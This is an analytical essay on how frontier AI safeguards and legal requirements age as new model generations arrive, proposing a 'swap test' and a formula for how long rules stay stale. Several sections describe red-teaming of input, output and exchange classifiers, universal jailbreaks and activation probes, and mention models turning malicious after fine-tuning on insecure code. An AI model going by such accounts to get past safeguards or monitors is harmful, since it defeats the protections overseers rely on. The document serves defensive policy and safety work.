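# Dependence of frontier AI safeguards on particular model generations

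## Safeguards, model generations and the levels of law

Safeguards for frontier AI are measures developers take to keep the most capable general-purpose AI models from causing severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Some are technical, such as training a model to decline dangerous requests. Others are organizational, such as guarding the machines that hold the model or telling a government when something has gone wrong. California, New York and the European Union have begun to write such measures into law. But developers release new models every few months, while a law may stay unchanged for years.

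A model-tied safeguard is one that people must rebuild, retune or re-test when the model changes, while a model-agnostic safeguard keeps working without redesign. Anyone drafting a frontier AI law needs to know which kind each duty depends on, because an outdated detail is much harder to replace in a statute than in an agency's handbook.

### How developers build, release and replace a frontier model

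A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use, so the label moves to newer models as the field advances. Toner and Fist, summarizing expert workshops that two Washington research centers held in 2023, contrasted this with a definition that covers any model above a fixed level of risk. A fixed level would eventually include models far behind the leaders. Toner and Fist thought the moving definition was more feasible for regulation.

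Such a model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text, images and audio through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model with selected examples, and with rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones. Then they combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content, into a system that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Some developers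 offer access only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards.

The distinction between model and system has legal consequences. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. A duty to test "each new model" would arise once in this case, whereas a duty to test each system would arise twice.

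A model generation is a newly trained or substantially retrained model that replaces an earlier one, as opposed to a minor update. Because the weights change, the developer can't assume that what it trained into the old model carries over to the new one. Abilities change too, though not always because the new model is bigger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answer. Models that accept images or audio as well as text give users new ways to make harmful requests. Developers also give models tools that let them browse the web, run programs, keep notes and pursue a goal with little supervision. By one estimate cited in the same report, the complexity of the software tasks such agents can complete doubles about every seven months, which would more than triple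 it in a year.

Even the settings available to outside testers change between model generations. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a running list of models and features being phased out, includes "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into an answer. Newer Claude models return an error when a request sets it to anything but the default, so a test procedure that prescribed another temperature would not work on them.

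Old and new models overlap for months. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and its list showed sixteen active models after the late November 2026 update. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, exactly one year after the date in the model's version name. Opus 5 came out on July 24, 2026, the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it, and will be retired no sooner than July 24, 2027. If the other retirement dates on the list also fall twelve months after release, the company released five Opus models between February and September 2026, or about one every eight weeks. Outsiders can hardly tell which of these were new generations and which were updates, because the company chooses its own version numbers and the public knows little about how developers make their most advanced models.

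### Six safeguards

Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests. Developers often write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them, and what it learns is stored in its weights. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. Partly for that reason, developers add classifiers, separate systems that screen a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as plan the production of a pathogen or find and exploit flaws in software. The result often determines how strong the other protections must be.

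The remaining safeguards concern the company more than the model. Incident reporting means telling an authority about serious failures or misuse after they happen, so that others can learn from them. Organizational security protects the weights and the whole development environment against theft, including by employees. Governance review is how a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable and what has to happen before release, sometimes with an outside evaluator checking the work. It is usually based on a safety framework, the developer's written policy for assessing and managing severe risks. Bengio and colleagues counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one by November 2025.

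Developers layer these measures, hoping that one will work where another fails. Bengio and colleagues see a need to keep developing, testing and refining the technical layers because the models, the attackers' methods and the science keep changing. They do not say how much of this work each new model requires. The amount matters a good deal to legal drafters, because a classifier that needs an afternoon's retuning poses a different problem from one that engineers must rebuild from scratch.

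### Four levels at which law can speak

A legal requirement can be set at any of four levels, which differ in who writes the text and how hard it is to change.

| Level | Who writes it | How far it binds | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Fully; courts enforce it | The legislature passes an amendment |
| Regulation | An agency, under a power that a statute gives it | Fully, within the limits of that power | The agency drafts a new text, usually takes public comments, and adopts it |
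| Technical standard | A standard-setting body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Voluntary, unless a law refers to it | A committee of experts agrees on a new edition |
| Guidance | The authority that applies the law | Not binding in itself, though firms tend to follow it | The authority publishes a new version |

A single duty can be spread across all four levels. A statute might require developers to test for dangerous abilities, and a regulation might list those abilities. A standard could then set out how to run a sound test, and guidance could show what a good test report looks like. Choosing where to put the detail is much like what legal theorists describe as the choice between exact rules and open principles. When a detail moves down the levels, elected legislators lose direct control over it, and in standards and guidance it may lose its binding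 force. An agency can revise a detail only if a statute has already empowered it to do so. Toner and Fist therefore argued that a regulator would need authority to update the definition of a frontier model regularly.

A text at a lower level of law is not necessarily more up to date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that existing standards on AI risk, including two that ISO and the IEC published jointly in 2023, mainly address systems built for a single purpose. Experts had largely written them before frontier models emerged. The paper describes the technical papers of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as "easily updatable". However, only a public authority's advice counts as guidance in the legal sense, so a company has no official assurance that following an industry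 group's paper will satisfy a regulator.

### A clause that names its test

Suppose a legislature enacts this invented rule: "Before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall use the forty tasks of Intrusion Test 1.0 to measure the model's ability to break into computer systems. If the model solves more than twenty, the developer shall release it only to vetted customers."

In the year of enactment, the best models solve eight tasks. The next generation solves twenty-six, and its developer limits access, as the legislators intended. The generation after that solves all forty, as does every later frontier model. A model that is good at contest puzzles now gets the same score as one that can find unknown flaws in every major web browser, and the law keeps both from the general public, however good their safeguards are. The forty tasks and their solutions have also been circulating online,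 so a perfect score may partly reflect memorization. Developers must still run the useless test, and they break the law if they replace it with a harder one, until an amendment takes effect. The revision lag is the time between a requirement becoming outdated and its replacement applying.

Something similar has happened to a real test, though no statute was involved. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collected forty tasks from four professional hacking competitions, in which contestants must find a weakness in a program and exploit it to retrieve a secret string. The fastest human teams had taken between two minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the task. The researchers gave the tasks to eight leading models of the time, which could run commands and read the results. Without hints, the models solved only tasks that the fastest teams had finished in 11 minutes or less. The best scores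 left a lot of room for improvement, and the researchers intended the test "to remain relevant for years to come".

Cybench was useful as a measure of the frontier for about twenty months. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench task it was given, on all ten attempts at each, and judged the test "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models. Anthropic had run only 35 of the forty tasks, for infrastructure reasons, so a statute that required all forty would have put the company in breach despite the perfect score. Zhang and colleagues designed Cybench so that others could add harder tasks over time, and a clause that fixed the list at forty would have lost that advantage.

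Anthropic still limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, much as the invented clause would have required. It cited the model's advance in cyber abilities, above all its skill at finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. Scores on the older tests would have been a poor guide. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum score, which could hide how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Anthropic writes that no public test of that skill was hard enough when it released the model, and that academic researchers then produced two harder ones within about a month. The ability named in the clause was therefore as relevant as ever, but the older tests no longer measured it well. Cybersecurity has moved unusually fast, and one test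 cannot show how quickly others will become outdated.

### The usual sorting

Cases like this one support a common view of what belongs in legislation, which is that the type of safeguard determines how long one version of a requirement stays sound after it takes effect. On this view, refusal training, classifiers and capability evaluations age quickly because they depend on the model, so their details should stay out of statute. A legislature can safely fix incident reporting, organizational security and governance review in law, because these depend on the company and therefore last.

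Parts of this view have prominent backers. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) opposed rigid government standards because evaluation methods "become outdated within months", and asked for laws that make developers disclose their safety practices. Anthropic has an interest here, since it would have to obey any stricter rule, but the Cybench episode supports the factual claim for at least one test. Toner and Fist had earlier reached a similar order, but they ranked ideas by whether they were mature enough to enact in 2023, not by how long they would stay sound once enacted. They thought requirements to report to government about frontier models were ready, with security requirements the next closest, and that it was premature to mandate particular capability evaluations because no agreed set existed. They also placed incident sharing among the ideas that needed more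 study, whereas the usual sorting places it among the safest choices.

Anthropic's position has since changed. In its 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company says that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and asks for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, a robust security program and a government power to block dangerous releases. This is compatible with its earlier remark about methods, since a law can require testing without naming a test. But it means that a safeguard's type is a weaker guide to how long it will last than the usual classification assumes, because a duty to evaluate may stay sound for a long time while any particular evaluation does not.

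The detailed version of Anthropic's proposal would require developers to publish a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, whenever they release a covered model or add a major new capability. They would also have to report on overall risk at least every six months, and on critical safety incidents soon after they happen. Only the system card is tied to model releases, which roughly fits the usual sorting. But a calendar deadline doesn't show whether a duty's contents will still suit later models. The sorting would be wrong about classifiers if engineers could adapt one from model to model with little work, and wrong about incident reporting if a definition of "incident" written for chatbots did not cover the harm that autonomous agents do.

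## Taking a safeguard apart and estimating how long each part lasts

A single requirement can combine wording that will stay sound for decades with a number that will be wrong within a year, yet safeguards are usually sorted as if every part would last equally long. Drafters can instead split the requirement into parts, imagine that the next model has arrived, and grade how much work each part would then need. A simple formula turns these grades into an estimate of how much of the time the law would be out of date.

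### The six parts of a requirement

Most requirements contain six parts, though drafters often leave some of them unstated:

- purpose: the harm that lawmakers want to prevent
- coverage: which developers and models have to comply
- duty: what they must do, in general terms
- method: how they must do it
- pass mark: the result that satisfies the rule or triggers a further obligation
- evidence: what the developer must show to an authority or the public

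Ziosi and colleagues use a similar division for the planning stage of risk management, which they split into scope, objectives and criteria.

The invented clause about Intrusion Test 1.0 can be divided into parts. Its unstated purpose is to keep the general public from using AI to break into computer systems. It covers developers of frontier models. Their duty is to measure a model's hacking ability before release and to limit access if the ability is high. The method is the forty tasks, and the pass mark is twenty solved. The clause requires no evidence, so suppose the legislature adds a signed score sheet that the developer must file with a regulator for every model. When later models solved all forty tasks, the method and the pass mark failed. The other four parts were as sound as before, and repealing the whole clause would have discarded them.

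### Swapping in the next model

The swap test gives each part of a safeguard one of five grades, based on what someone would have to do to that part if a developer replaced its current model with the next generation tomorrow.

| Grade | What the new model makes necessary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to do | The part works as written | The duty to measure hacking ability before release |
| Re-run | Someone repeats the same procedure and records a new result | The signed score sheet |
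| Retune | The design stays, but settings or values change | The pass mark, if solving twenty tasks no longer indicates the same danger |
| Redesign | Experts must devise a different method | The forty tasks, once models solve all of them |
| Redefine | Lawmakers must change what a term means or who has to comply | "Frontier model", if the law defines it by a fixed amount of training computation |

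A new model can create work for the developer without requiring the legislature to change the law. A duty to test every new model stays sound even though the developer must rerun the test each time. Retuning only sometimes requires a change in the law, since an engineer can change a software setting within hours, but changing a number in a statute takes an amendment. Redesigning a method or redefining a term causes trouble whenever the outdated version appears in the legal text.

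OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) illustrates what re-running and retuning involve. For the new model, the company strengthened its protections against sensitive cyber requests and repeated misuse, then spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and hardening the system against realistic attacks. This took engineers a lot of work, but a law requiring developers to test their protections against realistic attacks before release would not have needed to change.

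Evidence usually has to be collected again even when the underlying fact hasn't changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) attached the same business pitch to founders of different genders, origins and universities, then asked language models from five providers whether they would fund the startup and with how much money. Facchini ran the experiment in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. Founders from elite universities did better in all sixteen runs, so the bias lasted longer than the individual models. The 2025 measurements, however, were out of date a year later. Three of the four models first tested were no longer available by the same route. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name, but the advantage it gave to elite founders had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size.

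The experiment concerned fairness in investment, not severe harm, and Facchini repeated each 2026 run only once, so some of the changes are hard to tell from chance. But evidence about dangerous abilities also describes one model on one date, so it has the same weakness. New York City's law on automated hiring tools accepts a bias audit for up to a year. According to Facchini, AI providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before changing or retiring a model.

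The swap test needs a second round that keeps the model the same and changes something around it. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A duty that applies only to a "new model" would not have required anyone to test the result. The model can also change while the name customers request stays the same. Since October 8, 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a test report filed under the old name describes a model that customers no longer get.

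### Four things a part can depend on

The grades measure how much work a new model causes. To estimate when that work will be needed, a drafter has to know what each part of the safeguard depends on. For legal purposes, it helps to distinguish four kinds of dependence.

Anything learned by one model or measured on it, such as its trained refusals and test scores, depends on **the model's weights**. These parts need renewal whenever the developer retrains the model, even if the new version is no more capable than the old one, so the developer's release schedule determines how long they last.

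**The level of ability.** A test stops being informative when models reach its maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. This one release exhausted three tests in different fields. How quickly tests wear out depends on the whole industry, because a law that applies to every frontier model needs a test that still works on the strongest one.

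The shelf life of such a test is roughly the range of ability it can measure divided by the speed of progress. Epoch AI tracks progress with an index that combines results from many tests. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem before answering, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A test that covers 14 points would therefore last a year at the faster pace and 28 months at the slower one. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to about April 2024, so shelf lives estimated from older tests will probably be too long.

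**Attackers' current techniques** can change on any day, whether or not a developer has released anything. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, members of the public who were invited to attack AI models with specially written inputs succeeded more than 60,000 times. A statute that listed the attacks a model must withstand could become outdated even if no model on the market changed. The swap test doesn't detect this, so the drafter should also ask what would happen to each part if someone published a new attack tomorrow.

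Changes in how developers build models and how people use them are less frequent, but they can affect the definitions in a law. Some laws set compute thresholds, which impose duties once a model's training computation exceeds a certain amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute more while it answers, which a training threshold does not count. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an analysis of British AI policy, likewise suggests that reasoning models might require lawmakers to adjust the scope of regulation and focus more on what models can do. In terms of the swap test, lawmakers would then be redefining the coverage but could keep the purpose and the duty.

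A part of a safeguard that depends on several conditions lasts only until the first of them stops holding. For example, a list of forbidden inputs for a text-only chatbot fails when attackers find a new phrasing or when the chatbot starts accepting images, whichever comes first.

### The share of time a rule is stale

Suppose a requirement takes effect, stays sound for T months and then goes stale. Its replacement takes effect L months later, also stays sound for T months, and so on. T is the shelf life and L the revision lag. Each cycle lasts T + L months, and the requirement is stale for L of them:

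share of time stale = L / (T + L)

The figures in this table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Shelf life (T) | Revision lag (L) | Share of time stale |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months, for a statute | 80% |
| 6 months | 9 months, for an agency's regulation | 60% |
| 6 months | 1 month, for guidance | 14% |
| 60 months | 24 months, for a statute | 29% |

The share of time a requirement spends out of date depends only on the ratio between how long it lasts and how long it takes to revise. If the two are equal, it is out of date half the time. To be out of date no more than a quarter of the time, it must last at least three times as long as its revision takes, or six years for a statute that takes 24 months to revise. A requirement that lasts five years would be out of date for a larger share of the time in a statute than a six-month requirement would be in guidance.

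The formula assumes that a requirement fails on a single day, but most tests lose their value gradually. It also assumes that every version lasts the same time and every revision takes the same time, although an agency that sees a failure coming can start work early and shorten the lag, perhaps to nothing. Finally, it assumes that each new version is up to date on the day it takes effect, which is the assumption most likely to make the table too optimistic about real legislation.

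Lawmakers stop changing a text some time before it takes effect. Let M be the number of months a method lasts after the text is frozen, and F the number of months the text stays frozen before it takes effect. The method's shelf life in force is T = M − F, or zero if F is at least as long as M. When T is zero, the formula gives L / L, so the rule is stale 100% of the time. For example, if a method lasts six months and the text is frozen for nine, the method has been out of date for three months when developers first have to follow it. Every replacement made in the same way would have the same fault. Starting the next revision early helps only if the drafters can still change the wording late in the process.

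Rules are sometimes frozen for years before they apply. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. In 2026 it postponed the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027. If legislators had written a particular test into those duties in 2024 and left it unchanged, the test would have to last about three and a half years to still be current when the duties first applied.

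### Real intervals between models

Release dates can replace some of the illustrative shelf lives, but the result depends heavily on what one counts. In Epoch AI's table, the top score rose ten times between March 31, 2025 and June 9, 2026, or about every 44 days. Some gains were tiny. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, well within the margin of error. Anthropic's Opus line went from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 5 in July 2026 in six steps averaging 71 days.

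Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026), a newsletter analysis of 67 releases up to July 2026, counts all of a company's flagship models together. The average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026 at Anthropic, and from 103 to 52 to 35 at OpenAI. The industry-wide gap fell to eight days, but Segreto warns that this is largely because more companies now release models. The figures for individual companies are therefore more useful to a drafter estimating how often a developer would have to repeat a test.

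Counting only whole-number releases gives much longer intervals. Opus 5 came 14 months after Opus 4. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and GPT-6 Astra almost 13 months later, on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president called the new model a "generational leap", according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These intervals are closer to what "model generation" suggests, but models can improve considerably within them. By April 2026, OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index was nearly 12 points above GPT-5's, achieved by a model whose version number still began with five.

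### Real times for changing the law

There is much less evidence on the revision lag. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but frontier AI laws are so new that few have been amended. The best example is the EU AI Act. The European Commission proposed amending it on November 19, 2025, and the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, just over eight months later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

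The revision lag begins when a requirement goes stale, but the eight months exclude the time before anyone proposed a change. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, and another firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), describes the 2026 changes as the Act's first formal amendments. A detail already stale in August 2024 would therefore have gone almost 24 months before the first opportunity to correct it. Much of the amendment postponed deadlines, which probably takes less technical work than agreeing on a new test.

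The illustrative figures for the other levels of law must stand for now. Bengio and colleagues point out that most official frameworks for general-purpose AI were new in 2025, so agencies have had little time to revise them. Technical standards may also be slow to change. The two ISO/IEC standards from 2023 that Ziosi and colleagues consider a poor fit for frontier AI were still the current editions when their paper appeared in 2026, which suggests a lag of at least two years.

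The formula can now use 8 months as a low estimate for a statute and 24 months as a high one. The shelf lives in the next table come from the Opus releases, the interval between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the 20 months that the hacking test Cybench stayed useful at the frontier.

| Detail written into a statute | Shelf life | Stale with an 8-month lag | Stale with a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
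| A value measured on one Opus model | 2.3 months | 78% | 91% |
| A detail that fails with each whole-number generation | 13 months | 38% | 65% |
| Cybench as the required test | 20 months | 29% | 55% |

The Cybench row is too favorable because it assumes that the law took effect on the day the test came out. If a legislature had copied the test into a bill that day and the law had taken effect eight months later, the test would have had twelve months of useful life left, and the share would rise to 40%. If the law had taken 24 months, it would have taken effect four months after the test stopped being informative about the strongest models.

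### What a stale rule does

Two rules can be out of date for the same share of the time and do very different amounts of damage. Some outdated rules merely stop being useful. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) describes how this happens to tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Researchers calibrate the requests to current models, newer models learn to refuse them, and eventually the test barely distinguishes safer models from less safe ones. A law requiring such a test would waste some working hours and could reassure people who mistook high scores for proof of safety, but developers could still run better tests alongside it.

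Other stale rules misdirect effort, as Facchini's results for the Chinese developer DeepSeek show. Among founders who received money, the older DeepSeek model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more on average, and its successor only €9,403 more. Under a rule that limited this difference, the successor would have looked much better. But the gap in funding rates, also in favor of elite founders, grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A company trying to satisfy the rule would have worked on the amounts, even though most of the bias was now in the decision to invest.

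The third kind of harm occurs when a rule blocks better methods, as the invented clause did by making it illegal to replace the useless test. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experimentation, and concludes that legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general". *From Turing to Tomorrow* shares the concern about rules becoming rigid, but proposes a regulator flexible enough to adapt them. In the formula, general wording lengthens T and a flexible regulator shortens L. However, general wording tells developers less about what they must do, and a flexible regulator needs enough expertise to notice when a method has failed.

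The kind of harm a stale detail does can matter more than how much of the time it is stale. Suppose an idle test does society one unit of harm for each month it is stale, and a rule that blocks better methods does ten. If the test is stale 80% of the time, it does 0.8 units of harm a month on average. The rule does 1.4 units even if it is stale only 14% of the time. A drafter who can regularly review only a few details should therefore start with those that developers are not allowed to replace.

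## Refusal training and input classifiers

Refusal training and classifiers, usually classed among the safeguards that become outdated fastest, both need work whenever developers replace a model, but some parts need much more than others. A written policy on what to refuse can serve several generations with small edits, whereas a monitor fitted to one model's internal computations stops working when that model is replaced.

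### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually train refusals in five steps:

1. They write a policy on which requests the model should decline and which similar ones it should answer. It might allow questions about how vaccines work and rule out help with making a virus more contagious.
2. They collect example requests from both sides of that line.
3. The model answers the examples, people rate the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the best-rated ones more likely. The technical name for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
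4. They attack the model themselves and train it to refuse the requests that got through, a method known as adversarial training.
5. They measure how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones.

The swap test gives the products of these steps quite different grades.

| Product | What a new model makes necessary |
|---|---|
| Written policy | Usually nothing, unless the model can do something the policy doesn't mention |
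| Training examples | Additions to cover new abilities and new attacks |
| Training recipe, meaning the order of the steps, the scoring of answers and the settings | Retuning |
| Trained behavior | Running the whole training again |
| Measured refusal rate | Running the test again |

The policy, the examples and the recipe outlast any one model because they are documents and programs stored outside it. Bengio and colleagues describe open-source projects that publish training data, code and recipes, so other organizations can reuse these materials too. Reuse also carries over any faults in them. For example, human ratings can be inconsistent or systematically wrong, and a developer that reuses old ratings may teach the new model the same mistakes.

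Refusal behavior exists only in a model's weights, and even modest retraining can disturb how the model behaves. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, models further trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

### Requests the old training never covered

A developer can repeat the old training perfectly on a new model and still leave gaps, because the new model can do things the old examples don't cover.

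A chatbot might be trained on text conversations to decline requests for dangerous information. If its successor can run programs, users can ask it to act instead of explain, for example by logging in to a list of machines. This could be routine maintenance or a break-in, depending on who owns the machines, and the request may not reveal that. If a model accepts images, the part of a request that matters may be in a photograph, while the accompanying question is harmless by itself.

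Long tasks differ even more from the old examples. The user states a goal once, and the model chooses perhaps hundreds of steps on its own. A harmful step may be one no user asked for. Examples that pair one request with one answer don't teach a model when to stop partway through a task.

Developers have trouble anticipating such cases. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for foreseeing misuse remain immature because a frontier system's abilities depend on its context, instructions, tools and surrounding software, and most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Bengio and colleagues add that more autonomous models work in more varied settings, which gives attackers new openings if safeguards do not carry over from training.

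New abilities can also make the written policy outdated, though it is otherwise the most durable part of these safeguards. A policy will generally last longer if it names the harm rather than the form of the model's output. For example, a rule against "helping anyone break into computers" still applies when a model can break in by itself, whereas a rule against "giving instructions for breaking into computers" does not.

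### Classifiers that check text

The simplest classifier checks the text of each request before the main model answers it, and often a second one checks the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rewords them, and another model invents attacks based on descriptions of known ones. Engineers use this material to train an input classifier, which judges the request, and an output classifier, which scores the answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

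Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people, some of them experienced at attacking AI systems, to try to defeat it. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that works on nearly all harmful requests in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), no participant got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

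One report that at first looked like a success came from a software error, which let participants receive a little more text after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The safeguard as a whole failed even though the classifier worked, so testing the classifier alone would have missed the problem.

The prototype refused far more requests than later versions. Anthropic then trained improved classifiers to block information on chemical weapons and tested them automatically with attacks excluded from the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and presumably almost all of the additional requests refused were harmless. Running the system took 23.7% more computation.

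The 86% figure shows how little a model's own refusals may achieve against people determined to get around them. Classifiers provided most of the protection in this test, so their durability matters to a drafter.

A developer that replaces its main model can keep the same text classifier, because the classifier works on text and not on the main model's weights. The developer still needs to add training examples when attackers find new methods, when the constitution covers a new danger, or when the main model starts to accept inputs other than text. It must also re-test the classifier together with the new model, even if the classifier is unchanged.

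One reason for this is the strength of the main model. Getting past a classifier often makes the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A stronger successor might lose just as much accuracy and still be good enough to help someone do harm, so the same classifier would provide less protection.

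### Classifiers that check the whole exchange

Some answers look harmless when read without the question. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this in Anthropic's earlier design, which judged requests and answers separately. They replaced it with an exchange classifier, which first scores the request, then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the model writes.

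The team reused much of the earlier work. They trained the new classifier on the same kind of synthetic examples and needed no special training method, because the existing type of input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. In the comparison, the old design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new one Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues did not expect the difference in models to affect the result much, since earlier tests had shown that protection depends mainly on the classifier. If they are right, this is good evidence that text-based screening can transfer from one model to another.

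An exchange classifier is probably tied a little more closely to the main model than an input classifier, because it evaluates that model's answers as well as people's requests. If a new model writes much longer answers or fills them with commands to other software, engineers will need examples of such answers, but they can keep the classifier's design and most of the older examples.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more computation than the earlier pair. To reduce this, the team put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checked all traffic and passed on only about a tenth. They also rebuilt the main classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the older Claude Haiku 3.5, and this alone cut its computation to about a third. The classifiers protected Claude Opus 4 throughout. Classifiers can therefore become outdated simply because better ones are available, regardless of when new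 versions of the model they protect are released.

A statute written in early 2025 might reasonably have required separate input and output classifiers, which were then the best-documented design. A year later, the statute would have required Anthropic to keep using a design that the company had found to be weaker and more expensive than its replacement.

### Probes on the model's internal activations

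While a model processes text, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that uses them to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. A standard function turns the score into a probability.

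A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations that the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. A probe on all of its layers would use about 188,000 activations for each token, or word fragment, and need about 377,000 arithmetic operations. A small text classifier with four billion weights would need about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

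A probe also can't be reused on a new model, because each weight in the formula applies to one particular activation. In a new model, the activation in the same position may represent something quite different, and if the model has a different size, that position may not exist. Anthropic ran its probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the finished system had to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its probe used Sonnet 4.5's activations.

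To refit a probe, engineers run labeled exchanges through the new model, record the activations and calculate new weights. Then they choose the score at which the probe raises an alarm and test the result. They can reuse the same labeled exchanges when the model changes. Sharma and colleagues had noted that the examples generated from their constitution could train both probes and text classifiers. Anthropic's later team needed only about a quarter of its examples to train a probe, and adding more did not improve it. The probe is therefore the most closely tied to a particular model of the three designs, but engineers already have most of what they need to replace it.

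In Anthropic's finished system, a probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. When engineers refit the probe, they also have to check that these weights and the alarm thresholds still work, so even the reusable text classifier may need new settings.

### Results after a year of rebuilding

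Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive systems by paying people to try to make them answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table gives each system's computing use relative to the oldest system's.

| System | Computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
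|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

If the oldest system in this table added 23.7% more computation, as the one Sharma and colleagues described did, then the newest adds less than 1%. The newest would refuse about 500 ordinary requests per million, compared with the 3,800 extra refusals in 2025. Anthropic measured the lower rate on real traffic in December 2025.

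The gain in protection is less certain. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the newest system and found one serious failure. At the oldest system's failure rate, they would have found about four. Even if the newest system were no better than the oldest, chance alone would produce one failure or none about one time in nine. The team also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series, so the four rates are not strictly comparable. Experts outside the paid program later found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

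A regulator writing one of these figures into a rule would have to decide what the figure measures. An attack success rate depends on who attacks and for how long, and a refusal rate depends on what users ask, so both can change while the safeguard stays the same.

### Longer inputs

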